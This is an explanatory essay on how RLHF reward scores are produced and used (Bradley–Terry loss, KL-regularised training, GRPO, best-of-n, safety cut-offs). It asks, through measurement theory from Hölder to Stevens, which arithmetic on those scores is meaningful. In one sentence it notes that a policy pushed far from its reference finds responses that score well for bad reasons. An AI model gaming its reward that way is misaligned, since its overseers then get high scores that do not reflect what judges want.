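# Measurement scales and meaningful arithmetic on reward model scores

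## How preference judgements become reward scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Judges compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers with higher numbers. Engineers use RLHF for goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of "post-training", alongside the imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

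A judge who picks one answer over another records a choice, not a quantity. Engineers nevertheless subtract, average and add the reward model's scores, and discard answers that score below a threshold. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, offers a way to examine which of these calculations describe the answers rather than just the way the numbers were assigned.

### From a choice to a score

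*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later systems. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but did not reliably answer questions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the texts that users send), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. This produced a first *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule by which an agent acts. A language model's policy is the probability of each possible response to each prompt.

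The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the work yields far more comparisons than prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes one such pair from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer, and the record contains only that preference, not how much better the answer was.

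Judges also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so a model of their choices has to predict the probability that a judge will prefer one response to the other.

The *reward model* does this. Engineers usually take a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Given a prompt x and a response y, the new model returns a *reward score*, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength p, its *worth parameter*, and assumes that

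P(judge prefers A to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1, judges should choose A three times in four. A reward score is the logarithm of the worth, so that p = e^r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The score gap r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

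The running example uses two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. Each has its own three responses, with invented scores.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Poem | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

On the medical prompt, A scores 1.5 higher than B, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. So the reward model predicts that about 82 in 100 judges would choose A, odds of roughly 4.5 to 1.

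Training adjusts the reward model until such predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

If a judge chooses medical answer A over B, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the judge chooses B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from one prompt and processed them together, because a reward model trained on the pairs in shuffled order overfitted after a single pass through the data.

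This loss does not account for the strength of a preference. Meta tried to add it for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators marked their choice on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the loss used a larger margin between the two reward scores when annotators saw a larger difference. Lambert notes that Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale. The loss without a margin remains the usual choice.

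### Putting the scores to use

In the third stage of the pipeline the policy produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of the judges, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away. *KL-regularised training* looks for the policy π that maximises

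the average over prompts x of [ the average of r(x, y) over responses y from π, minus β × KL(π, π_ref) ].

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy from the imitation stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this case it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's own responses. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference model. If the new policy gives the medical answer A ten times the probability that the reference model gave it, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the response counts for 1.77 instead of 2.0.

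*Best-of-n selection* is a simpler use of the scores that leaves the policy unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 3, it returns response A on both prompts of the running example. Some developers also train the policy to imitate the selected responses, a procedure called rejection sampling. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four rounds of Llama 2's RLHF, then combined it with reinforcement learning.

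### The arithmetic

Between them, these procedures and the reports that engineers write about them put reward scores through most of elementary arithmetic.

The loss uses subtraction, and so does group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. The scores of the three medical answers have a mean of 0.5, so they become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive result marks a response that scores above its group's mean, and a negative result marks one that scores below it.

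GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Medical answer A is 1.5 above its group's mean and poem A is only 0.83 above its own, but the poems' scores are closer together. After the division, the medical answer has a value of 1.22 and the poem 1.34, so the poem now ranks higher.

The KL-regularised objective averages over prompts, and so do some progress charts. For each training prompt, Meta took the highest and the median score among several samples. It then averaged each over the prompts and interpreted the difference as the potential gain from rejection sampling. In the running example, the highest scores average 3.5 and the medians average 2.25, so the "potential gain" is 1.25, which combines scores from medical and verse prompts.

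Developers may also want to combine the scores of several reward models. Llama 2 had one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. Meta used the safety score when its staff had tagged the prompt as risky or when that score was very low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Developers could instead take a weighted sum. With a weight of one half on each score, a response that scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for safety receives 0.5.

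Adding rewards over the steps of a task predates language model training. Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which an agent acts many times in a row and tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over all steps, often with later rewards discounted. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, so its undiscounted return is the number of steps at which the room is within that range. The 2017 work on human preferences applied the same sum to learned scores. Its judges compared short film clips of an agent's behaviour, and it assumed that their choice depended on the reward summed over each clip. A chat model usually takes only one step, a whole response that receives a single score, but some reward models score every step of a chain of reasoning, which raises the question of a total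 again.

People divide one score by another when they describe a rise in the mean score from 2.0 to 2.5 after training as "an improvement of 25 per cent". InstructGPT's best-known percentage comes from counting choices rather than dividing scores. Judges preferred its outputs to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of direct comparisons.

Finally, cut-offs turn a score into a decision. For Llama 2, Meta set the cut-off for unsafe responses at 0.15 on a safety score that it had converted to a range from 0 to 1. On Meta's test set, 89 per cent of the flagged responses were unsafe, and the cut-off caught 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. To gather data for a reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) averaged four independent judgements of each response, took the difference between the averages for two responses, and kept only pairs that differed by more than 1.

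A cut-off may also apply across prompts. Lambert uses an example table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. Taking the best response to each prompt selects one response per prompt, whereas taking the five highest scores in the whole table selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

### Which results depend on the numbering

This arithmetic rests on premises that the judges never stated. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the history of two of them. The first is that preferences can be quantified at all, an idea they follow from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to Ramsey. The second is that a higher reward means better behaviour. They also observe that the optimisation methods came from control engineering, where a designer can usually define success. Even if we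 accept both premises, they imply only that better responses get higher numbers, not that the numbers can be divided, added, or compared between a medical answer and a poem.

In the running example, the best poem scores 5.0 and the best medical answer scores 2.0. Does this mean the poem is 2.5 times as good as the medical answer? Response A leads response B by 1.5 on the medical prompt and by 1.0 on the poem prompt. Does the larger gap mean that the choice between A and B matters more in the medical case?

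Part of the numbering of reward scores is a convention. Before reinforcement learning began, OpenAI shifted all of InstructGPT's scores by a constant so that the example answers its contractors had written averaged 0. The shift changed no predicted choice, and another laboratory could legitimately have put the zero somewhere else. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) consider a shift that affects only the responses to one prompt. Best-of-n selection still picks the same response to that prompt, but a cut that keeps the top 30 per cent of responses from many prompts may now keep different ones. For any operation in the inventory, a result depends on the convention if an equally legitimate renumbering would change it.

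## Extensive and intensive magnitudes

The number assigned to a length depends on the unit, so the same rod is 100 centimetres or about 39 inches long. But some statements about lengths hold in every unit. A 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end are as long as a 5-metre rod, and the sum also holds in inches. Temperatures do not add this way, since mixing water at 20 °C with water at 30 °C does not give water at 50 °C.

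A *magnitude* is any attribute that comes in greater and lesser degrees. It is *extensive*, like length, if some way of joining two objects into one, called *concatenation*, behaves like addition, so that the number for the whole is the sum of the numbers for the parts. It is *intensive*, like temperature, if there is no such operation. The sum of two scores, such as 2.0 and 0.5, would have an obvious meaning if joining two responses added their quality. Otherwise the sum needs some other justification.

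Immanuel Kant gave the distinction its classic form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), though he defined it by how a mind represents things and not by an operation on objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes him as saying that in an extensive magnitude "the representation of the parts makes possible the representation of the whole". For example, we can picture a line only by drawing it part after part. We take in an intensive magnitude, such as warmth or colour, all at once, and we think of its degree by imagining it fading until nothing remains.

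Kant changed his wording, and perhaps his view, about what has a degree. Giovanelli (2017), in *The Sensation and the Stimulus*, points out that the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* assigned intensive magnitude to both the sensation and the reality corresponding to it, whereas the second mentioned only "the real" that is the object of sensation. Reward modelling has a similar problem, because a judge's liking for an answer and the answer's merit are different attributes.

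### How rods get their numbers

To measure length from scratch, we start by laying two rods side by side to see which sticks out. Comparing rods this way puts them in order, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C.

Next we join rods end to end in a straight line and compare the result with other rods. The joined rod is longer than either of its parts. Its length doesn't change if we reverse the order of the parts or replace one with another rod of equal length.

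Finally we pick one rod as the standard, make copies of it and count how many it takes to match the object. Suppose a table is longer than 12 copies and shorter than 13. If we cut the copies into tenths, the table might be longer than 126 pieces and shorter than 127, which puts its length between 12.6 and 12.7 rods. Finer pieces narrow the range further.

In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder set out what a magnitude has to be like for this procedure to work. His axioms amount to the following:

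- Any two magnitudes are equal, or one of them is greater.
- For every magnitude there is a smaller one.
- Any two magnitudes a and b have a definite sum a + b.
- This sum is greater than a and greater than b.
- If a is less than b, some magnitude makes up the difference.
- Grouping makes no difference: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
- The series has no gaps. If we divide all magnitudes into a lower and an upper class, some magnitude marks the boundary.

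Hölder did not need to assume that a + b = b + a, because it follows from the list. The *Archimedean property* also follows from the list: enough copies of any magnitude, however small, add up to more than any other magnitude.

Such axioms imply that a numbering φ exists with φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b), and that every other numbering with this property is φ multiplied by a positive constant. Once we give the standard rod the number 1, counting fixes the number of every other rod. If we give the standard rod the number 2.54 instead, every other number is also multiplied by 2.54, so the ratio of two lengths does not depend on the unit. The encyclopedia article *Measurement Theory* (2015) credits Hölder with making explicit how the ratios of a continuous quantity correspond to the positive real numbers.

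The physicist Norman Campbell called this kind of measurement *fundamental* because it does not rely on measuring anything else. He contrasted it with *derived* measurement, which relies on measuring other magnitudes. For example, we find density by dividing mass by volume, and temperature from the volume of a column of mercury. His fundamental magnitudes include weight, where we join objects by placing them on the same pan of a balance, and electrical resistance, where we join resistors by connecting them in series.

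Resistance also shows that whether a magnitude adds depends on how the objects are combined. Two resistors in parallel have less resistance than either has alone, and two rods laid side by side reach no further than the longer one. A magnitude is therefore extensive if at least one suitable operation exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a derived magnitude can become fundamental when someone discovers a new operation.

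### Where temperature fails

We can order buckets of water by temperature, but pouring them together does not add their temperatures. Two buckets at 20 °C make a larger quantity of water at 20 °C, and a cool bucket poured into a warm one gives a temperature in between. This breaks Hölder's requirement that the sum exceed each part. Larroulet Philippi recounts in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that medieval followers of Aristotle already used this point against attempts to quantify heat. They argued that two bodies in contact did not make a greater heat in the way that two bodies make a greater length.

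Equal temperatures are not interchangeable either. One litre of water at 20 °C cools a bucket of water at 30 °C less than ten litres at 20 °C would. The temperature of the mixture depends on the amounts of water as well as the two temperatures, so no renumbering of the thermometer would make pouring behave like addition.

Physicists use the same pair of words in another sense, which Georg Helm introduced in 1898 and Richard Tolman in 1917. A property is extensive if it grows in proportion to the size of the system, as mass and volume do, and intensive if it does not depend on size, as with temperature and density. Physicists start with numbers already assigned to the property and consider how they change when the system doubles, whereas measurement theorists consider whether the numbers can be assigned by joining objects.

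Confusing the two senses leads to mistakes. Density is intensive in the physicist's sense, but its ratios are still meaningful, since gold is about seven times as dense as aluminium in any unit. And if a reward model's scores increased with response length, this would not show that quality adds up.

### The dispute over sensation

In 1860, the physicist Gustav Fechner published a method for measuring sensations, which made it a practical question whether an attribute without a concatenation can be measured at all. He built on experiments by Ernst Heinrich Weber, whose subjects could not feel the difference between weights of 32 and 33 ounces. Whether they noticed an increase depended on its size relative to the starting weight. If β is the strength of the stimulus, the smallest noticeable increase Δβ is a fixed fraction of β.

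Fechner then assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in the sensation, γ. In the reconstruction that Giovanelli gives, this leads to Δγ = k Δβ/β, where k is a constant. Fechner took the relation to hold for infinitely small steps as well, and adding these up gives

γ = k ln(β/β₀),

where β₀ is the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation. Under this law, doubling the stimulus always adds the same amount to the sensation, about 0.69k, whether the stimulus was faint or strong to begin with.

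In 1882 the physiologist Johannes von Kries, in *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz*, attacked the assumption about equal steps. Measurement requires us to equate one change with another. An instrument can show that two increases in weight are equal, but it is unclear what it would mean for two increases in sensation to be equal. According to Seron (2011), *The Fechner-Brentano Controversy on the Measurement of Sensation*, the main argument is that the intensity of a sensation does not contain smaller intensities that we could count, as a minute contains sixty seconds. Von Kries concluded that the equality of two steps of intensity is a convention, and that the dispute over whether sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus was about words.

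Von Kries distinguished this from the complaint that sensations are hard to measure. The claim that all the liquid water on earth weighs exactly 100 kilograms is false, which is possible only because it has a definite meaning. The claim that one conversation is ten times as boring as another, he wrote, is neither true nor false.

His question applies to the scores of the three medical answers, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The steps between them are both 1.5, but this leaves open in what respect they are equal. The Bradley–Terry model offers the explanation that each step corresponds to the same odds that a judge will choose the higher-scoring answer. Franz Brentano had raised a doubt about this kind of explanation in 1874. He argued that just noticeable increases in sensation are all equally noticeable by definition, but not necessarily equally large.

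Von Kries's argument may apply too broadly. Alexius Meinong objected, as Seron reports, that it covers every intensive magnitude, including the physical ones that von Kries considered measurable. Von Kries's answer for physics was that explicit conventions reduce intensities to counts, lengths and times. Population density, for instance, is a number of people divided by an area. The physicist Ernst Mach took a similar view of temperature. Thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so two temperature steps that are equal by one fluid are unequal by another, and he held that there is no fact about which fluid expands uniformly until we choose one as the standard.

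The history of the thermometer also supports a more hopeful reading, in which scientists can justify a convention about equal steps by how well it fits with everything else they know. Larroulet Philippi describes how scientists gradually came to trust temperature readings by connecting temperature with other quantities and checking the predictions that followed.

Campbell thought psychology had nothing of the kind to offer. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists, now known as the Ferguson Committee after its chairman, to report on "Quantitative Estimates of Sensory Events". Much of the argument concerned a loudness scale by the American psychologist S. S. Stevens. Campbell argued that fundamental measurement was impossible because nobody can join sensations as one joins weights, and that derived measurement was impossible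 because no law linking sensation to stimulus was universal enough. In his view, sensations could only be ordered. The committee published its final report in 1940 without reaching agreement. The criticism was vigorous enough that *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) treated it as an attack on the concepts behind psychologists' practice. Stevens replied with a much wider definition of measurement and a classification of scales.

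Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, considers that reply an evasion. He distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building a procedure to estimate its amount. Training a reward model accomplishes only the instrumental task, because the model assigns a number to every response whether or not quality is quantitative.

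### Intervals without joining

Hardly anyone now accepts Campbell's requirement of a concatenation operation. Larroulet Philippi points out that this requirement would rule out measuring temperature or the mass of a planet. Measurement theorists have found two ways to obtain meaningful intervals from comparisons alone.

One way is to order differences. Suppose judges can tell us, for any four responses, whether going from the first to the second is a larger improvement than going from the third to the fourth. For their comparisons to be consistent, whenever the step from A to B is at least as large as the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is at least as large as the step from E to F, the step from A to C must be at least as large as the step from D to F. If this holds, the responses vary finely enough in quality, and an Archimedean condition is met, then we can assign the responses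 numbers whose differences match the judges' ordering. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point.

Steps between responses can be concatenated, even though the responses themselves cannot. Adding two temperatures is not meaningful, but a rise from 10 to 20 °C followed by a rise from 20 to 30 °C makes a rise of 20 degrees. Likewise, the step from medical answer C to B followed by the step from B to A makes the step from C to A.

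This route assumes that the differences are comparable, which Michell has come to doubt for psychological attributes. Larroulet Philippi illustrates Michell's argument with depression. One patient may be more depressed than another because of greater anxiety, and a third more depressed still because of suicidal thoughts. The order is clear, but the two differences are of different kinds, and Michell denies that either is larger. Something similar could be true of the medical answers if B is worse than A because its tone is cold, and C is worse than B because it contains an error. Larroulet Philippi replies that people who hope to measure such attributes need not accept Michell's description of what they are measuring, though he thinks they then need to give a better one.

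The other way is *additive conjoint measurement*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It needs only a ranking of things that vary in two respects. Suppose a judge ranks nine versions of a medical answer from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), one for each combination of three levels of accuracy and three levels of clarity.

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
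|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium accuracy | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| High accuracy | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks give only an order, but in this table we can reproduce that order by adding a contribution f from accuracy and a contribution g from clarity. For example, if f is 0, 4 and 10 at the three levels of accuracy and g is 0, 2 and 7 at the three levels of clarity, the nine sums fall in exactly the judge's order.

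For this to be possible, more accuracy has to be an improvement at every level of clarity, and more clarity at every level of accuracy. That condition is *single cancellation*, and the table meets it, since the ranks rise along every row and down every column. The harder condition is *double cancellation*. The judge prefers medium accuracy with low clarity to low accuracy with medium clarity (3 against 2), and high accuracy with medium clarity to medium accuracy with high clarity (8 against 7). If the contributions add, then

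f(medium) + g(low) > f(low) + g(medium),

f(high) + g(medium) > f(medium) + g(high).

When we add the two lines, f(medium) and g(medium) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

f(high) + g(low) > f(low) + g(high).

So if the contributions add, the judge must also prefer the accurate but unclear answer to the clear but inaccurate one, and it does (6 against 5). If those two ranks were swapped, every row and column would still rise, but no numbers for accuracy and clarity would reproduce the ranking by addition. A ranking alone can therefore refute the hypothesis that the contributions add.

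With only nine versions, many sets of numbers fit. More levels narrow the choice, because we can then use clarity to measure accuracy. We find the increase in accuracy that makes up for a given loss of clarity, then the next increase that makes up for the same loss, and count the two increases as equal. Luce and Tukey proved that if the levels are fine enough and no step is infinitely larger than another, the numbers are unique except for a common unit and a zero point for each factor.

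The scale is still partly conventional. Replacing every number with its exponential keeps the order but changes the intervals, and the contributions then multiply instead of adding. The conditions also allow for no noise, but InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some pairs of qualities fail the first condition, single cancellation. For example, clarity improves a correct answer but may make a dangerous one worse, because the user is more likely to follow it.

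### Pasting two answers together

Either of these routes could justify intervals between reward scores, but neither gives meaning to the sum of the scores themselves. For that, we would need a way to combine responses, just as we combine rods by laying them end to end. For an agent that acts over many steps, we could join stretches of its behaviour in time. For written responses, the natural candidate is to paste one answer after another and present the result as a single response to the same prompt.

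Suppose one correct answer to the medical question gives the right dose of a medicine, and another lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. The two pasted together make a better answer than either alone. An examiner who awards a mark for every correct point would give the combined answer exactly the sum of the two marks. The answers might repeat each other, but a defender of addition can reply that rods must not overlap either when their lengths are added, and nobody considers this a problem for length.

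The comparison with rods is weaker than it looks, because we can always move two rods apart so that they don't overlap, but two answers that both state the dose repeat each other however we arrange them. Good answers to the same question usually have a lot in common. Pasting an answer to a copy of itself doubles the reading time without making the answer better, just as combining two buckets of water at 20 °C leaves the temperature at 20 °C.

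Repetition also causes a problem that no renumbering can fix. Suppose that judges consider the answer about the dose and the answer about the symptoms equally good, and that a third answer gives the dose again in other words. The third answer adds nothing when pasted to the dose answer but a lot when pasted to the symptoms answer, so swapping one part for another of equal quality changes the quality of the whole. Swapping rods of equal length never changes the total length, but swapping one litre of water for ten litres at the same temperature can change the temperature of a mixture. The quality of a pasted answer is therefore not the sum, the average or any other function of the qualities of its parts.

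The Archimedean property is also doubtful, at least for the poem. Enough short rods laid end to end will be longer than any long one, but a judge who asked for a poem would probably not prefer limericks to a great sonnet, however many limericks there were.

Adding scores can give a bad ranking when a good answer is joined to a harmful one. If response C, which scores −1.0, recommends a dangerous dose, appending it to response A gives a sum of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Response B scores 0.5, so the sum ranks an answer that could poison the user above a harmless one. The best defence of addition is that −1.0 was the wrong score for C. Extensive magnitudes can be negative, as electric charge can, and if the dangerous advice scored −50, the combined answer would score −48 and rank below B. For small faults, addition seems to describe fairly what judges do, since they forgive one wrong date in a long and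 useful history lesson.

It works less well for serious harm. If each good answer counts for 2.0 and the good answers do not repeat each other, 26 of them outweigh the −50 for the dangerous dose, but a judge who thinks that the dose disqualifies the response will not accept that any number of good answers can make up for it. A more basic problem is that no fixed score for a passage is right in every context. The same dangerous advice can be part of an excellent answer if it is followed by an explanation that it is a common and deadly mistake.

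Quality is most likely to be additive when a prompt contains two unrelated questions. The two parts of a response then hardly affect each other, so a better answer to one question plausibly improves the whole by the same amount whatever the answer to the other. One could check this by treating the two answers as the factors of a conjoint table and testing for double cancellation. If double cancellation held, the contributions of the two parts would add, but their zero points would still be arbitrary, so the result would not be a count of standard units of quality. When responses answer a single question, pasting them together does not behave like addition, so by this test their quality is intensive.

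## Types of scale and the test of a meaningful operation

A scale can support some arithmetic without supporting all of it. For example, adding two temperatures is not meaningful, but one rise in temperature can be twice another. Stevens (1946) built on this in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, his reply to the committee that had argued over his loudness scale. He counted any assignment of numerals to objects according to a rule as measurement, and sorted scales by how much their numbers could be changed and still serve their purpose.

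On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only labels, as on football shirts, and any two can be swapped. An *ordinal* scale fixes only the order. The usual example is Mohs's scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. An *interval* scale such as Celsius also fixes the relative sizes of differences, but the unit and zero point can be chosen freely. A *ratio* scale such as length has a fixed zero, so only the unit can be chosen. Stevens thought that physical addition had received more attention than it deserved. He claimed that someone with three suitably built balances could make a set of standard weights without ever placing two of them in the same pan.

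He then matched statistics to scales. The median suits an ordinal scale because the object in the middle of a ranking stays in the middle however we stretch the numbers. The mean requires an interval scale because an object at the mean stays there only if we stretch all the numbers evenly. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, requires a ratio scale.

### Facts, numbers and renumberings

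*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) took the question of which scale a given set of observations produces, which Stevens had not settled by proof, and turned it into a mathematical problem. This approach is now called the *representational theory of measurement*. Its standard treatment is *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (first volume 1971).

The theory starts with a set of objects and the relations among them. For hardness, the objects are minerals and the relation is that one scratches another. We then look for a way to assign numbers to the minerals so that one mineral gets a higher number than another exactly when it scratches the other. A *representation theorem* gives conditions under which such an assignment exists. Here the main condition is that scratching has no cycles, so if A scratches B and B scratches C, then C does not scratch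 A.

A *uniqueness theorem* identifies all the other mappings that would represent the same observations equally well. Mohs's scale assigns 1, 2 and 3 to talc, gypsum and calcite, but 1, 10 and 11 would also represent which mineral scratches which. The renumberings that turn one valid mapping into another are the *admissible transformations*, and they define the type of scale.

| Scale | Admissible transformation | What is meaningful | Everyday example |
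|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | which of two values is greater | places in a race |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | order, and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | x → x + b | all of the above, and the size of a difference | floor numbers, with the ground floor as 0 or 1 |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | order, ratios of differences, and ratios of values | length |
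| Absolute | none | any statement about the numbers | the number of people in a room |

Stevens did not include a difference scale, and he treated counts as a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes gave counts a type of their own, because we can't change the unit of a count such as seven people. They also showed that the logarithms of a ratio scale form a difference scale. For example, if we convert a weight from kilograms to grams, we multiply the number by 1,000, which adds 3 to its base-ten logarithm.

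We cannot tell the type of a scale from the numbers alone. The list 1, 2, 3 could be counts, finishing places in a race or shirt numbers. Suppes and Zinnes point out that we also have to know which facts the numbers represent and which relation between the numbers represents those facts. Printing a reward score to four decimal places, or finding that the scores follow a bell curve, does not show whether equal gaps between scores mean anything.

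### The test of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the measurements in it. Suppose the temperature reached 100 °F yesterday and 110 °F today. The statement that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15. Now suppose three daily maxima are 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

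To apply the test, we rewrite the statement with transformed numbers and check whether algebra can reduce it to the original. If it can't, one example in which the truth value changes is enough to show the statement is not meaningful. We can test the statement "the mean of group 1 exceeds the mean of group 2", with three scores in each group.

| | Original numbers | 12 replaced by 6 | Doubled, plus 10 |
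|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 2, 12 (mean 5) | 1, 2, 6 (mean 3) | 12, 14, 34 (mean 20) |
| Group 2 | 3, 4, 5 (mean 4) | 3, 4, 5 (mean 4) | 16, 18, 20 (mean 18) |

Replacing 12 with 6 leaves all six scores in the same order, so it is admissible on an ordinal scale. But group 1, which had the higher mean, now has the lower one, so the statement is not meaningful on an ordinal scale.

On an interval scale that replacement is not admissible, because it changes one gap and leaves others unchanged. We may only multiply every score by the same positive number a and add the same number b. This turns each group's mean M into aM + b, whatever the size of the group, so the higher mean stays higher. In the last column, group 1 still has the higher mean.

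More specific claims about the means require a scale on which more is fixed. Group 1's lead is 1 in the original numbers and 2 in the last column, so its size is meaningful only if the unit is fixed. Group 1's mean is 25 per cent higher in the original numbers but 11 per cent higher in the last column, because the percentage depends on the zero point.

A few comparisons of means are still meaningful on an ordinal scale. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) gives the exact condition, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. At every cut-off, the share of group 1 at or below it must be no larger than the share of group 2, and at some cut-off it must be smaller. Scores of 3, 4 and 12 meet this condition against scores of 1, 2 and 5, since each is higher than its counterpart. The scores in the table do not, because group 1 has both the highest score and the two lowest.

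The test applies to whole statements, not to single operations, so there is no general answer to whether we can add numbers on a given scale. Whether two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's can depend on whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Comparing two mean temperatures also involves addition, but the result is the same in both. Even on a ratio scale, some statements that involve addition fail the test. For example, whether the combined length of two rods exceeds the square of a third rod's length can change with the unit.

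### One unit, several zero points

A set of numbers can also fall between the rows of the table of scales. Suppose that surveyors in two valleys measure their hills in metres, each team from its own valley floor, and nobody knows which floor is higher. The northern hills are 300 and 500 metres high and the southern hills 200 and 500. The two teams share a unit but not a zero point. The admissible transformations are

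x → ax + b_k,

where a is the same for all the hills and b_k is a constant that may differ from one valley k to the next. If the unit is fixed as well, a equals 1.

Differences within a valley remain comparable across valleys. The two southern hills differ by 300 metres and the two northern hills by 200, wherever the valley floors lie. But we cannot tell which hill reaches highest above sea level. The northern hills have a higher mean height above their valley floor, 400 metres against 350, but if the southern floor lies 100 metres above the northern one, the southern hills are higher above sea level on average. First-order dominance would not help either, because its conclusions hold when all the heights are stretched together but can change when only one valley's heights shift.

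Some comparisons of means are still meaningful. If Anna climbs the 500-metre northern hill and the 200-metre southern one, her mean is 350. If Ben climbs the other two, his is 400. Raising the northern zero point by any amount changes both means equally, because Anna and Ben each climbed one hill in each valley. Suppes and Zinnes describe a similar case where x and y are on separate difference scales. If we add l to every x and n to every y, every sum x + y grows by l + n, so a claim that the sum is the same for all objects keeps its truth value. The claim fails the test if x is a person's weight and y is their height, because we could change the unit of one without changing the unit of the other.

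The corresponding transformation of reward scores adds a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt. If we subtract 4 from the three poem scores in the running example, they become 1.0, 0 and −0.5. The gaps between the poems do not change, but the best poem goes from 3.0 ahead of the best medical answer to 1.0 behind it. Whether this shift is admissible depends on which facts reward scores represent.

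### What "permissible" means

Stevens's lists of statistics spread more widely than the reasoning behind them. Textbooks printed charts matching each type of scale to the right test, and some statistical software refused to run tests that didn't match. Williams (2021) reports in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most psychology students still learn the rules. Stevens himself was less strict. He conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, and thought outlawing the practice would probably do no good.

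Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, attacked the rules with a story. A retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. A statistician calculates that all the numbers put into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, whereas the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The professor protests that the numbers are mere labels. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician replies. He divides the difference of 4.0 by 16.0 and multiplies by the square root of 1,600, which gives 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a random sample would produce a figure this extreme less than once in a hundred times. The professor then draws over a billion samples, and only two are as far from the mean as the freshmen's, so someone has evidently tampered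 with the machine.

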